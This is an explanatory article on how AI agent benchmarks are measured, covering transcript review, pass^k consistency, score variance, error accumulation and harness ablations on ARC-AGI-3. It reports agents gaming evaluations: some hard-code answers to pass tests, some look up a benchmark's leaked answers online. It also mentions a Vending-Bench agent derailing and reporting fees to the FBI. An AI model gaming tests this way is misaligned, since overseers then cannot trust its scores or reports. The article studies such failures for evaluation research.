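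For three of the benchmarks, the team had language models search 1,634 transcripts for six kinds of behavior, such as broken instructions and failed tool calls. Some of the behavior they found had inflated scores. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, the agent found the benchmark's own answers online. On SciCode and CORE-Bench, which test scientific programming and the reproduction of published results, some agents wrote plausible answers directly into their code to pass the tests. The team also found that a harness supplied with the customer service benchmark contained real test examples in its prompt. It had already paid for the runs and had to discard them.

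In other cases, the score understated what the model could do. In about 40% of failed tasks, the agent met at least one obstacle outside its control, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file. AssistantBench's instructions were to return a blank answer if the agent could not find the information, but the harness's instructions were to give an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models explained why they were abstaining, and the benchmark graded the explanation as a wrong answer. In more than 60% of failed tasks in AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, the agent's final answer broke an explicit instruction.

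A score is also the same for every kind of failure. Some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card and received the same zero as for declining to book, though the difference would matter a lot to a customer.

Kapoor and colleagues checked the method by reading a sample of the transcripts the search flagged. This shows how many flags were false alarms but not how many cases the search missed, so the eight leaked answers are better read as a minimum.

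### From a transcript to a cause

Using a transcript to explain an agent's actions assumes that the reasoning in it influenced them. Experiments on small models support this up to a point. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) gave two Qwen models files to move, some of them locked. Events during the task switched locks on or off without reporting the result, so the agent had to work out which files it could safely move. The researchers then replaced the agent's reasoning with reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different. The agent acted on the substituted reasoning, even though the prompt still contained its original history, which contradicted that reasoning. Dots of the same length did not help as the real reasoning did, so the content of the reasoning mattered.

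The text is less reliable as a record of when the model made a decision. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, as it moved through a grid to fetch a key and open a door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a direction immediately. In the median case, its choice stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the text stated a decision, the choice had almost always settled earlier, typically by about 500 tokens. They also describe three cases in which the model, when asked separately, correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but walked into it anyway. A reader who finds the right fact in a transcript therefore cannot assume that the model used it. It is unknown whether larger models behave the same way, and some of them do not show their reasoning at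 all.

Another difficulty is that the same model might have succeeded from the same position. Aioanei and colleagues restored the game and the conversation at four points where failed ARC-AGI-3 runs had gone wrong, and let the model continue ten times from each. It completed the level in 19 of the 40 attempts with no help. Someone who had diagnosed the error, added a fix and tried it once would therefore have seen the model succeed about half the time, even if the fix did nothing.

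Readers also disagree about what a transcript shows. In the same study, frontier models with access to the games' source code judged whether the agent had tested its theory before relying on it. Of 32 runs, the first reading found such a test in 8, while a second reading, done with the same instructions but without seeing the first, found one in 21. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a model can be a competent judge of transcripts even if it is unreliable as an agent, since looking for one behavior is easier than acting over thousands of steps. That is plausible for a question like whether the agent used the wrong credit card, but judging whether an agent "tested its theory" requires much more interpretation, as do most of ARC Prize's categories.

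A behavior can be labeled accurately in a transcript and still may not be the cause of success or failure. In HAL, agents that verified their work were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark, but agents may verify more often on tasks that are already going well. Aioanei and colleagues trained their model to check its rules against the game record. Among replies that proposed a rule, the share that also checked it rose from 18% to 82%, but the number of levels completed on 30 new games fell from 141 to 55. The experiment shows that teaching an agent a habit associated with success can make it perform worse, though checking itself may not be the cause, because the trained model also wrote replies more than three times as long under the same time limit.

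Transcripts are most useful for finding a mistake and suggesting an experiment. In the game vc33, Aioanei and colleagues noticed that the model had overlooked a bar that briefly turned orange between two of the images it received. Starting from the same position, the model completed the level in 9 of 20 attempts without a hint about the color and in 17 of 20 with one. Similar hints made no difference at selected points in three other games.

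### Which failures newer models no longer show

Later replays suggest that the models' understanding of the games improved. In June 2026, ARC Prize observed that Claude Opus 4.8, unlike its predecessor, treated the games as systems of objects rather than as pictures, but still committed to a wrong intermediate goal. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that by July, Claude Opus 5 was translating games into algebra and writing equations for reflections.

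In September, GPT-6 Astra wrote notes in its own compact code. In the game s5i5, it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a sequence of changes to mechanisms it identified by color number. In another game, it noted the turn, the player's coordinates and facing direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. Notes like these contain what an agent needs to continue, and they commit it to a definite plan, which GPT-5.5's replays had lacked.

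ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But this result comes from the Provider Adapter, which retains the model's reasoning. Astra scored 98.6% with the adapter, about 36 points more than with the Standard harness at the same reasoning setting, so its notes did not fully make up for the missing memory in the Standard harness.

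With its reasoning retained, Astra finished nearly every level in few actions. It could hardly have done so if it had misunderstood the rules, because later levels combine what earlier ones teach. In this setup, it has therefore largely overcome two failures that ARC Prize described in May: learning an action's effect without its purpose, and winning a level without learning the game. ARC Prize has not classified Astra's remaining failures in the Standard harness in the same way. Smaller models still make these mistakes. In the November study by Aioanei and colleagues, the most common primary failure was a wrong theory of the level, in 38 of 109 selected runs. In one run of cd82, the model completed a level and treated this as proof that its whole table of paint movements was correct, including a movement it had not used.

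It is less clear whether models have stopped drawing misleading analogies. Witness is a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On a puzzle with familiar mechanics, Opus 5 stated the rules before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning considers this consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar games. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that a poor result on one unusual game could be an isolated regression, and The Decoder reports that Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on Witness overall.

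TextQuests and HAL tested models that developers have since replaced, so their results cannot show whether current models still misremember their own actions or book flights with the wrong card. Shortcuts may not become less common as models improve, since finding a leaked answer or a flaw in the scoring code takes skill. Kirgis and colleagues expect more capable agents to find more inventive shortcuts.

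## Repeated runs and long tasks

An agent that fails a task may complete it on the next attempt with nothing changed, as Aioanei and colleagues saw when they resumed failed ARC-AGI-3 runs. A pass rate from a single run doesn't show whether the agent would complete the same tasks again. A rate of 50% can come from an agent that always completes the same half of its tasks or from one that completes each task on half of its attempts, and anyone who plans to leave the agent unsupervised needs to know which.

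### Average success and consistency

Let p_i be the probability that an agent completes task i in one attempt, and N the number of tasks. Researchers report two measures besides the average:

```
average = (1/N) Σ p_i
pass@k  = (1/N) Σ [ 1 − (1 − p_i)^k ]     at least one of k attempts succeeds
pass^k  = (1/N) Σ p_i^k                   all k attempts succeed
```

Pass@k suits work where somebody can check several attempts and keep a good one, such as code with a reliable test suite. Pass^k, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced in *τ-bench*, suits work where every attempt takes effect, such as issuing refunds. The two can differ widely between agents with the same average:

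| | Average | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 90% | 43% | almost 100% |
| Nine tasks in ten always succeed, one never does | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If all tasks are equally hard for an agent, pass^k equals its average success rate raised to the power k. If some tasks are harder than others, pass^k is higher, because the agent keeps passing the easier ones. The gap between pass^k and the average raised to the power k therefore shows how concentrated the failures are in particular tasks.

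Nobody knows p_i exactly, so researchers estimate it from repeated attempts. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) estimates a task's pass^k as the share of all possible sets of k recorded attempts in which every attempt succeeded. With four successes in five attempts and k = 3, 4 of the 10 possible sets contain only successes, so the estimate is 40%. Cubing the observed success rate of 0.8 would give 51%, and this method overestimates pass^k on average.

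Some current agents resemble the second row of the table. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 desktop computer tasks five times each, at its low reasoning setting in the Codex harness. It got full credit on 42 tasks in all five runs, on two tasks in four runs, and on six tasks in none. The average is 87.2%, pass^5 is 84% and pass@5 is 88%. An agent with an 87.2% chance of success on every task would have a pass^5 of only 50%. Retrying would barely raise Astra's score here, and its six failures must have a fixed cause, either in the agent or in the tasks.

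DeepSWE-preview, an older open model trained for coding, is far less consistent. Bjarnason and colleagues tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports and feature requests from real software projects, with solutions graded by automated tests. In one harness, it solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five. It therefore solved more than a third of the tasks in some attempts but not others.

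### Customer service and other assistant tasks

The τ-bench benchmarks focus mainly on consistency. The agent talks to a customer played by a language model and uses tools under a company's rules. The score depends on whether the database ends up in the correct state. When Yao and colleagues published the first version in 2024, GPT-4o completed fewer than half the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

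In March 2026, *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder version, which gave agents 97 banking tasks and 698 internal documents to search. Some of the tools an agent needed appeared only in those documents. GPT-5.2 averaged 24.7% with one search method, and its pass^4 was 13.4%, the best of any agent in the study. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^4 would have been 0.4%. Instead, it could do about 13 tasks dependably, and its other successes came on tasks that it sometimes failed.

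Searching was only part of the difficulty. When Shi and colleagues put exactly the required documents into the context, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 39.7%. Its pass^4, the rate at which it succeeded four times in a row, was still about a third lower, at 26.8%.

Average scores have since doubled. At the start of December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which tests current models on the banking tasks, listed Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. Each of the 97 tasks is worth about one point, more than the gap between first and third, so the order of these three is not meaningful. The list does not include pass^k, and the doubled average does not show that consistency improved as much.

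Two models with nearly the same average can differ in consistency. On CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, which covers in-car assistants, GPT-5.2 averages 68% with a pass^3 of 53%, while Claude Opus 4.6 averages 67% with a pass^3 of 58%. Opus's lead in pass^3 comes from the ordinary tasks, where it scores 80% to GPT-5.2's 61%. GPT-5.2 leads 57% to 48% on the tasks that test for hallucination.

The broadest study of consistency is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, from Princeton (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, running each model five times on every task in two benchmarks. The benchmarks were GAIA, a set of research tasks that require web browsing and handling files, and the airline part of τ-bench, cut down to 26 tasks without known errors. The study measures consistency on a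 task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and it falls toward 0 as p approaches one half.

Consistency was low for all the models, and the newer ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models can attempt a task in more ways. By contrast, the models' estimates of their own chances of success had become noticeably more accurate.

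The Princeton study's consistency measure depends more on accuracy than the researchers intend. An agent that averages 95% cannot score below 0.81, however its failures are spread, so a capable enough agent will look consistent on an easy benchmark. GPT-6 Astra's five runs on the desktop tasks score 0.97 by the same formula. This may mean that models released after the study are more consistent, but the score comes from one model on tasks that were mostly easy for it.

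An impossible task lowers pass^k, since no agent can pass it, but counts as perfectly consistent under the Princeton formula. This helps explain why Kirgis and colleagues found that removing faulty airline tasks nearly doubled the share of tasks completed on all five attempts, while Rabanser and colleagues found no reliable gain in consistency. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the current release of the benchmark family, corrects some of the older tasks, so scores from before and after it are not directly comparable.

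### How far a score moves when nothing changes

Bjarnason and colleagues made the most thorough measurement of variation in a benchmark score. They ran three open models in two harnesses at two settings each, ten times per configuration, making 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Developers often announce gains of 1 or 2 points after a single run, but at the median standard deviation, detecting a true 2-point improvement with 80% probability takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

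An agent's average score can stay stable across runs even when the tasks it solves change a lot, because newly solved tasks offset newly failed ones. Six runs of *SWE-agent* (2024) with GPT-4 on a smaller set of coding tasks scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, but the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once.

Reruns show only part of the uncertainty, because they all use the same tasks. If the tasks are a random sample of the work someone cares about, and the agent attempts each one once, the standard error of a pass rate p is

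```
SE = sqrt( p (1 − p) / N )
```

Near a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is 7.5 percentage points for 45 tasks and 2.4 for 445. It includes chance variation both in the attempts and in which tasks the benchmark contains.

The share of tasks whose result changes between two reruns, f, gives an estimate of how much a score varies between reruns. A task with success probability p_i changes its result with probability 2p_i(1 − p_i), so a score on N tasks has a standard deviation of sqrt(f / 2N) across reruns. Liu and Han (2026) measured f on two sets of SWE-bench Verified tasks in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, which uses reruns to judge the effect of switching harnesses. For their 45 hardest tasks, the median f was 13%, which gives a standard deviation of 3.8 points. For 445 others, f was 6% to 8% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which gives about 0.9 points. That model's three pairs of rerun scores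 differed by 1.3, 1.4 and 1.8 points, which fits this estimate.

Rerunning a small set of tasks removes only part of the error in an agent's score. Averaging over very many runs of the 45 tasks would eliminate the 3.8 points of error from random variation between runs, but about 6.4 points from the choice of tasks would remain. Comparing two agents on the same tasks removes some of that error, since both face the same easy and hard ones. Even so, Liu and Han calculate that with one run each on 45 tasks, a true difference of 13 points between two configurations would be statistically significant only about half the time. By their calculation, 445 tasks would be enough to detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

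Large differences between agents remain clear despite this noise. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) tested eight agents three times on making whole programs run faster. An agent's reward on a single task typically varied by 7 to 13 points between runs, but its total score varied by only 0.6 to 3.9. The same agents placed first, second and last in every round. Only agents with similar scores changed places, such as Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3-Flash in third and fourth.

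According to Liu and Han, Srinivasan (2026) found that which agent made the attempt explained under 3% of the variance in outcomes, while the match between agent and task explained 7% to 23%. The first figure can be small even when the choice of agent matters, because it refers to single attempts, each of which either succeeds or fails completely. If two agents have pass rates of 50% and 60%, the difference between them accounts for only 1% of the variance in single outcomes, but it would be clear over 500 tasks. The larger share for the match between agent and task means that agents differ more in which tasks they can do than in how many.

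In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 31,000 attempts on 22 benchmarks to estimate how well a ranking would hold up under new conditions. They computed a reliability coefficient, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences rather than the conditions of the test. It ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 for complete agents, but from 0.15 to 0.84 for models regardless of harness. Adding any number of similar tasks would raise the coefficients for models by at most 0.10, because the benchmarks covered too few harnesses. The nine benchmarks from HAL used only two or three harnesses each, and many models ran in just one harness. Few agents had attempted the same task twice, so Hardy and colleagues could not separate luck between runs from an agent's unusual strengths on particular tasks.

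### Why identical runs diverge

A language model generates text one token at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the model should always take the most probable token. Bjarnason and colleagues tested every configuration at zero and found no reduction in the variation between runs. For Qwen3-32B in one harness, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. Zero temperature also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average performance in that harness by 11 points.

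Variation persists at temperature zero because computers round numbers. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one the model picks. The temperature-zero case matters less for current reasoning models because, as Rabanser and colleagues note, users can't set their temperature.

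Once one token differs, everything after it can differ too, because the model reads its own earlier output. Bjarnason and colleagues found that a typical pair of runs first differs within the first 1% of the text. In one of their examples, two runs of Qwen3-32B on a task from the web framework Django were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

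This case shows how a small difference can grow, but where two runs first differ does not show when their outcomes were decided. Two runs nearly always differ in wording early on, even when they produce the same solution. To find the point where the outcome was decided, researchers have to restart runs from various points, as Aioanei and colleagues did, and see where the chance of success changes.

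The environment also adds randomness. In the τ-bench family, a language model improvises much of what the customer says. Shi and colleagues had people check 194 conversations and found only four in which the customer made a mistake that could have prevented success. Such mistakes are therefore too rare to explain much of the agents' inconsistency. But the customer can still phrase a request differently each time, and an agent may handle one phrasing better than another.

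Some details of an environment stay the same across a laboratory's reruns but differ between laboratories. Microsoft (2026) found that agents working in a folder with "poc" (short for "proof of concept") in its name were more likely to leave out authentication and simplify error handling, apparently because they took the code to be temporary. Ten reruns in that folder could all give the same result, and the agent could still behave differently elsewhere.

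Infrastructure can also determine whether an attempt succeeds. A container with too little memory may kill a program that the agent was right to run, and a busy server can slow a model's replies until time runs out. Evaluators must then choose whether to count the attempt. Liu and Han exclude attempts lost to infrastructure faults but count those that reach a limit on time, context or output. Under this rule, one run of Qwen3.8-27B passed 19 of 43 tasks, or 44%. Counting the two excluded attempts as failures would have lowered the pass rate to 42%.

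An agent that fails after reaching a limit might have failed anyway, because an agent that has already gone wrong will often use up whatever time it has. In another run with the same model, nine attempts hit a time limit of 96 minutes, and six of them failed. When Liu and Han repeated the run with a much longer limit, no attempt timed out, but the number of tasks passed changed by only one.

### How errors accumulate

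Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to go wrong. Suppose an agent must get all n steps of a task right, and gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. It then completes the task with probability p^n. At 99% per step, it completes a 100-step task 37% of the time.

The same formula gives the task length at which success falls to 50%, approximately 0.69 / (1 − p) steps. This is 69 steps for an agent that succeeds at 99% of steps and 693 for one that succeeds at 99.9%. The second agent can handle tasks ten times as long, but a test of single steps would show a difference of less than one percentage point.

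*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested the formula on controlled tasks whose length the researchers could vary, including one in which the agent used tools in a loop. Success followed p^n in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The formula is most likely to hold on tasks like these, because their steps are similar and a program can check each result. It still failed in eight combinations, which is a reason for caution in applying it to messier work.

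Philosopher Toby Ord proposed a continuous version in 2025, in an essay on the half-life of AI agents' success rates. Ord used data from METR, which measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. If the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of that time, its success rate declines like a radioactive substance:

```
S(t) = 2^( −t / T50 )

T80 / T50 = log2( 1 / 0.80 ) ≈ 0.32
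T99 / T50 = log2( 1 / 0.99 ) ≈ 0.014
```

T50 is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, and T80 and T99 are the lengths at which it succeeds 80% and 99% of the time. If the model relating success rate to task length is right, an agent with a T50 of one hour would have a T80 of 19 minutes and a T99 of under a minute. A long T50 would therefore be a poor guide to the length of task that people could safely delegate.

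One problem with the half-life model is that tasks of equal length are not equally hard. Suppose half of the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half ten hours. The average success rate then falls to 80% at 38 minutes and to 50% at 2.6 hours. The first time is about a quarter of the second, whereas the half-life model predicts about a third. Beyond 2.6 hours, success declines more slowly than the model predicts, because most runs on the hard tasks have already failed and those still going are mostly on easy tasks. The half-life model can therefore hold for each task and still be wrong about a benchmark's average.

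In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the ranking of models changed as tasks got longer. This is another test of p^n, under which the ranking would be the same at every length. GLM-4.5 Air led on short tasks with 94.9% but came fourth on the longest with 66.7%. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B were almost level on short tasks, at 74.7% and 75.8%, but Llama was 20 points ahead on the longest. Chance could reverse the order of two closely matched models, though it is unlikely to produce a 20-point gap between them. Either the long tasks require different abilities, or the probability of an error changes during a run, and changes more for some models than for others.

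Agents can also notice and repair their mistakes. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but repairs 80% of those errors, only 0.2% of steps do lasting damage, and it completes a 100-step task 82% of the time instead of 37%. The curve still has the form p^n, so a good fit to that formula isn't evidence that agents never recover, because p may already include the repairs. Whether a repair is possible depends on the environment. An agent can edit a faulty file or walk back through a door, but it can't take back a refund that the customer has spent.

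An agent's earlier mistakes can cause new ones, which makes recovery harder. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues isolated this effect with a task that requires no planning. The model received a table of words and numbers, and on every turn it had to look up some words and add their numbers to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of wrong answers. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model got the next step wrong. The researchers call this tendency self-conditioning, and larger models showed it too.

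Seeing their own errors did not affect models that reason before answering, at least on this task. Frontier models now reason by default, so the rising error rates of older models may not apply to current agents. But the experiment altered only the text that the model read. In an interactive environment, a mistake also changes the state of the task, and even a model unaffected by seeing its errors still has to work with the wrong file or the empty bank account. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that nobody yet knows whether reliability over long runs follows a predictable law.

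### Runs that derail in a simulated shop

Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs introduced in 2025, shows how an agent can fail late in a long task. The agent runs a simulated vending machine business. It starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock by email, sets prices and collects the cash. Each action is easy, but the business has to stay solvent for months of simulated time, and a run can use more than 20 million tokens. Each model ran the business five times.

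Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model tested, ended with an average net worth of about $2,200, compared with $844 for a person who tried the same task once. Its worst run finished with $476, less than it had started with. All the models had runs that failed like this. Typically, an agent assumed an order had arrived before it had, found it could not stock the machine, and drew increasingly strange conclusions. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business and then reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

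Backlund and Petersson found no clear relation between when a run derailed and when its context filled up, although the harness kept only the most recent 30,000 tokens. The runs look more like a failure to recover than a result of forgetting, since the original mistake was small and waiting for the delivery would have fixed it.

These models are long out of date, and their rate of derailment can't be used to estimate how often current models derail. But the statistical difficulty remains for any agent on a task this long and expensive. If an agent derails in 10% of runs, there is a 59% chance that an evaluator will see no derailments in five runs. The evaluator would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

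## Experiments that change one harness feature

Reruns measure how much a score varies when the model and harness stay the same. An ablation changes one component of the harness. If the score then moves by more than it does between reruns, the change to that component caused the difference. Some of the largest effects found this way come from memory settings. The best-known case began when a model's developer was puzzled by its score on ARC-AGI-3.

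### OpenAI's two settings

In July 2026 OpenAI compared two harnesses for GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games. One was the official harness, in which the model spent a long time on each action and made little progress. The sequence of events within a turn explains why:

1. The model receives the current grid, reasons privately about what the objects are and what to try, and replies with an action and a brief note.
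2. The harness carries out the action and stores the reply, but deletes the private reasoning.
3. On the next turn, the model receives the new grid and the record of its earlier moves and notes. It can see that it pressed a key, but not the plan behind the move or the theory it was testing. It therefore has to work the game out again.
4. Once the history exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness also drops the oldest messages. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history holds at most 42 grids, and fewer if actions set off animations. By its hundredth action, the model can no longer see what its first moves did.

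OpenAI's other harness used the Responses API, the interface it recommends to developers. This version retained the private reasoning and used compaction instead of truncation. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

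The drop in Sol's output supports OpenAI's explanation, since a model that improved by thinking harder would normally produce more text. OpenAI observed that Sol spent less time on each action because it no longer had to interpret the game from the beginning.

Both scores come from the public games. Sol's official score of 7.8% comes from the semi-private games, and comparing 38.3% with it would make the gain look fivefold instead of threefold. The Decoder made a similar comparison when it reported that Sol's 38.3% beat Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, which is also a semi-private score. OpenAI's experiment does not show which model is better.

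The experiment also changed more than one thing, so the result shows only their combined effect. OpenAI reports that retained reasoning helped the model learn over time and that compaction then raised the score further, but it gives a score only for the two together. It also switched to a different interface and set the history limit in tokens instead of characters, which it considers nearly equivalent here. If each score comes from a single run of 25 games, the standard error of the 25-point difference could be as large as 12 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

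### The Provider Adapter

ARC Prize repeated the comparison in September with GPT-6 Astra, this time on the 55 semi-private games. Its Provider Adapter passes the model's reasoning from one request to the next, in the opaque form in which OpenAI returns it, and uses OpenAI's compaction for long histories. ARC Prize tested every reasoning setting in both harnesses:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
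|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The adapter gave a higher score at a lower cost in every row. These differences, across 55 games, are too large to be luck, and they strongly support the direction of OpenAI's earlier result. Because the adapter contains no information about the games, Astra's best Standard score of 62.7% greatly understates what the model can work out when it doesn't have to rely on its own notes to remember everything.

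TNW points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter scored 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Reasoning effort made a 45-point difference in the Standard harness but only a 3-point difference in the adapter. A model that keeps its earlier conclusions may need less thought before each move. But the adapter scores were so close to 100% that there was little room for them to differ. One game is worth 1.8 points, so the gap between 98.6% at "max" and 99.9% at "high" is less than one game.

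In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). That score also comes from the Provider Adapter, and the model scored 70.3% in the Standard harness. For Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Faisal gives 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without. The two models are therefore 20.5 points apart in the Standard harness and 2.5 points apart with adapters. The larger gap is of little use in choosing between them for work in which the harness retains their reasoning. The smaller gap is not much more informative, because both models score close to the maximum with adapters.

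### Why no reasoning beat a little reasoning

In the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.7 points higher with reasoning switched off than with reasoning set to "low". Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, which is about two standard errors even under the most pessimistic assumption about variation between runs.

A plausible explanation, though only an inference, is that with reasoning switched off the model works through the game in its visible replies, which the harness keeps, while at "low" it reasons briefly in hidden text, which the harness deletes. At higher settings, the model may reason well enough to reconstruct the game on each turn or to write better notes.

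The other figures are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. The run with no reasoning was the most expensive in the table, which the explanation would account for if long replies went back to the model with every later request. But it may also have cost more because a run that gets further in the games takes more actions. With the adapter, the order reverses, as the explanation predicts, but "low" leads by only 1.3 points.

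Low effort might also be harmful in itself. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of models steering a simulated four-legged robot through navigation tasks. On almost every model that had it, the lowest adaptive reasoning setting did worse than every other configuration, including no reasoning. Those were different models on different tasks, so the similar result may be a coincidence. Measuring the length of Astra's visible replies at each setting would be a simple first test of the memory explanation.

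The bottom row of the table also bears on the question OpenAI's experiment left open. The adapter still added 61.5 points with reasoning switched off, when there should be little or no private reasoning to retain. Unless the setting leaves some hidden reasoning in place, most of that gain must come from compaction or another difference between the two interfaces. Retained reasoning may therefore contribute less than people usually assume.

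### Separating perception from memory

A cleaner design tests each component alone and then both together. Two papers from 2025, which share several authors and much of their data, did this with well-known video games. *LMGAME-BENCH*, by Lanxiang Hu and colleagues, tested 13 models on six games with and without a harness. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments*, by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, tested the components separately on four of those games. Developers have since replaced all the models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, so the scores are not evidence of how current models perform. The design is still the clearest available example of a component ablation.

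The harness has two modules that the researchers can switch on and off. For these four games, the perception module reads object positions directly from the game program and gives them to the model as a table, with entries such as "Box at (2,3)". The memory module supplies recent states and moves and a short written reflection on them. The share of runs that beat random play was 60% without the modules and 86.7% with them.

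The table below shows results averaged over six models, with three runs each. Each game has its own scale, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Game | Neither module | Memory only | Perception only | Both | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Tetris | 13.2 | 13.8 | 20.1 | 17.3 | 10.2 |
| 2048 (merging numbered tiles) | 84.2 | 108.0 | 93.8 | 112.0 | 100.4 |
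| Candy Crush (matching sweets) | 87.1 | 129.4 | 148.0 | 294.9 | 116.5 |

The Tetris average with both modules uses GPT-4o's score of 14.0 from the paper's main results. The ablation results list 106.7, which is almost certainly a misprint, since it is GPT-4o's score in the game 2048.

Perception helped most in Sokoban and Tetris, which require knowing exactly where things are, and memory helped most in 2048. But the effect depended heavily on the model. In Sokoban, perception raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 1.0 to 6.0, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick scored zero with every combination of modules, probably because they couldn't plan the pushes even when given the boxes' positions.

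In 2048, nearly all the gain from memory went to those same three models. On their own they scored far below random play. Zhang, Yu and colleagues observe that models without built-in reasoning tended to repeat moves the game had already rejected. Memory raised GPT-4o from 70.4 to 107.0 and the other two to about 100, roughly the score of random play. Memory seems to have stopped them from getting stuck without making them good at the game. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could already reason before answering, scored slightly lower with memory than without.

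Candy Crush shows why it matters to test the modules together as well as separately:

```
memory alone:       129.4 −  87.1 =  42.3
perception alone:   148.0 −  87.1 =  60.9
both:               294.9 −  87.1 = 207.8
interaction:        207.8 − 42.3 − 60.9 = 104.6
```

Half of the total gain appeared only when a model had both modules. Adding one module at a time to the bare model would have shown two modest effects. Removing one at a time from the full harness would have lowered the score by 165.5 points for perception and 146.9 for memory, which together exceed the whole gain. Both results would be correct, but there is no unique way to divide the credit between components that depend on each other.

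The same difficulty applies to larger systems. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. The entry combined files that the agent kept across context windows, a compressed model, further training and many other elements. Frieder credits the result to many complementary choices rather than to any single component.

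According to *LMGAME-BENCH*, o3 wrote the reflections in the memory module used in the 2025 experiments, so part of the apparent benefit of memory for GPT-4o may be advice from a stronger model. The perception module takes exact positions from the game program, which removes the visual part of the task. A model that improves with this module has shown that it can plan from a correct description, but not that it can play from the screen.

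Across ten models, turning on both modules improved scores in all four games at the 5% significance level. The result for Candy Crush is strong (p = 0.002), but those for 2048 (p = 0.042) and Tetris (p = 0.049) would not pass a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the threshold to 0.0125 to account for the four tests.

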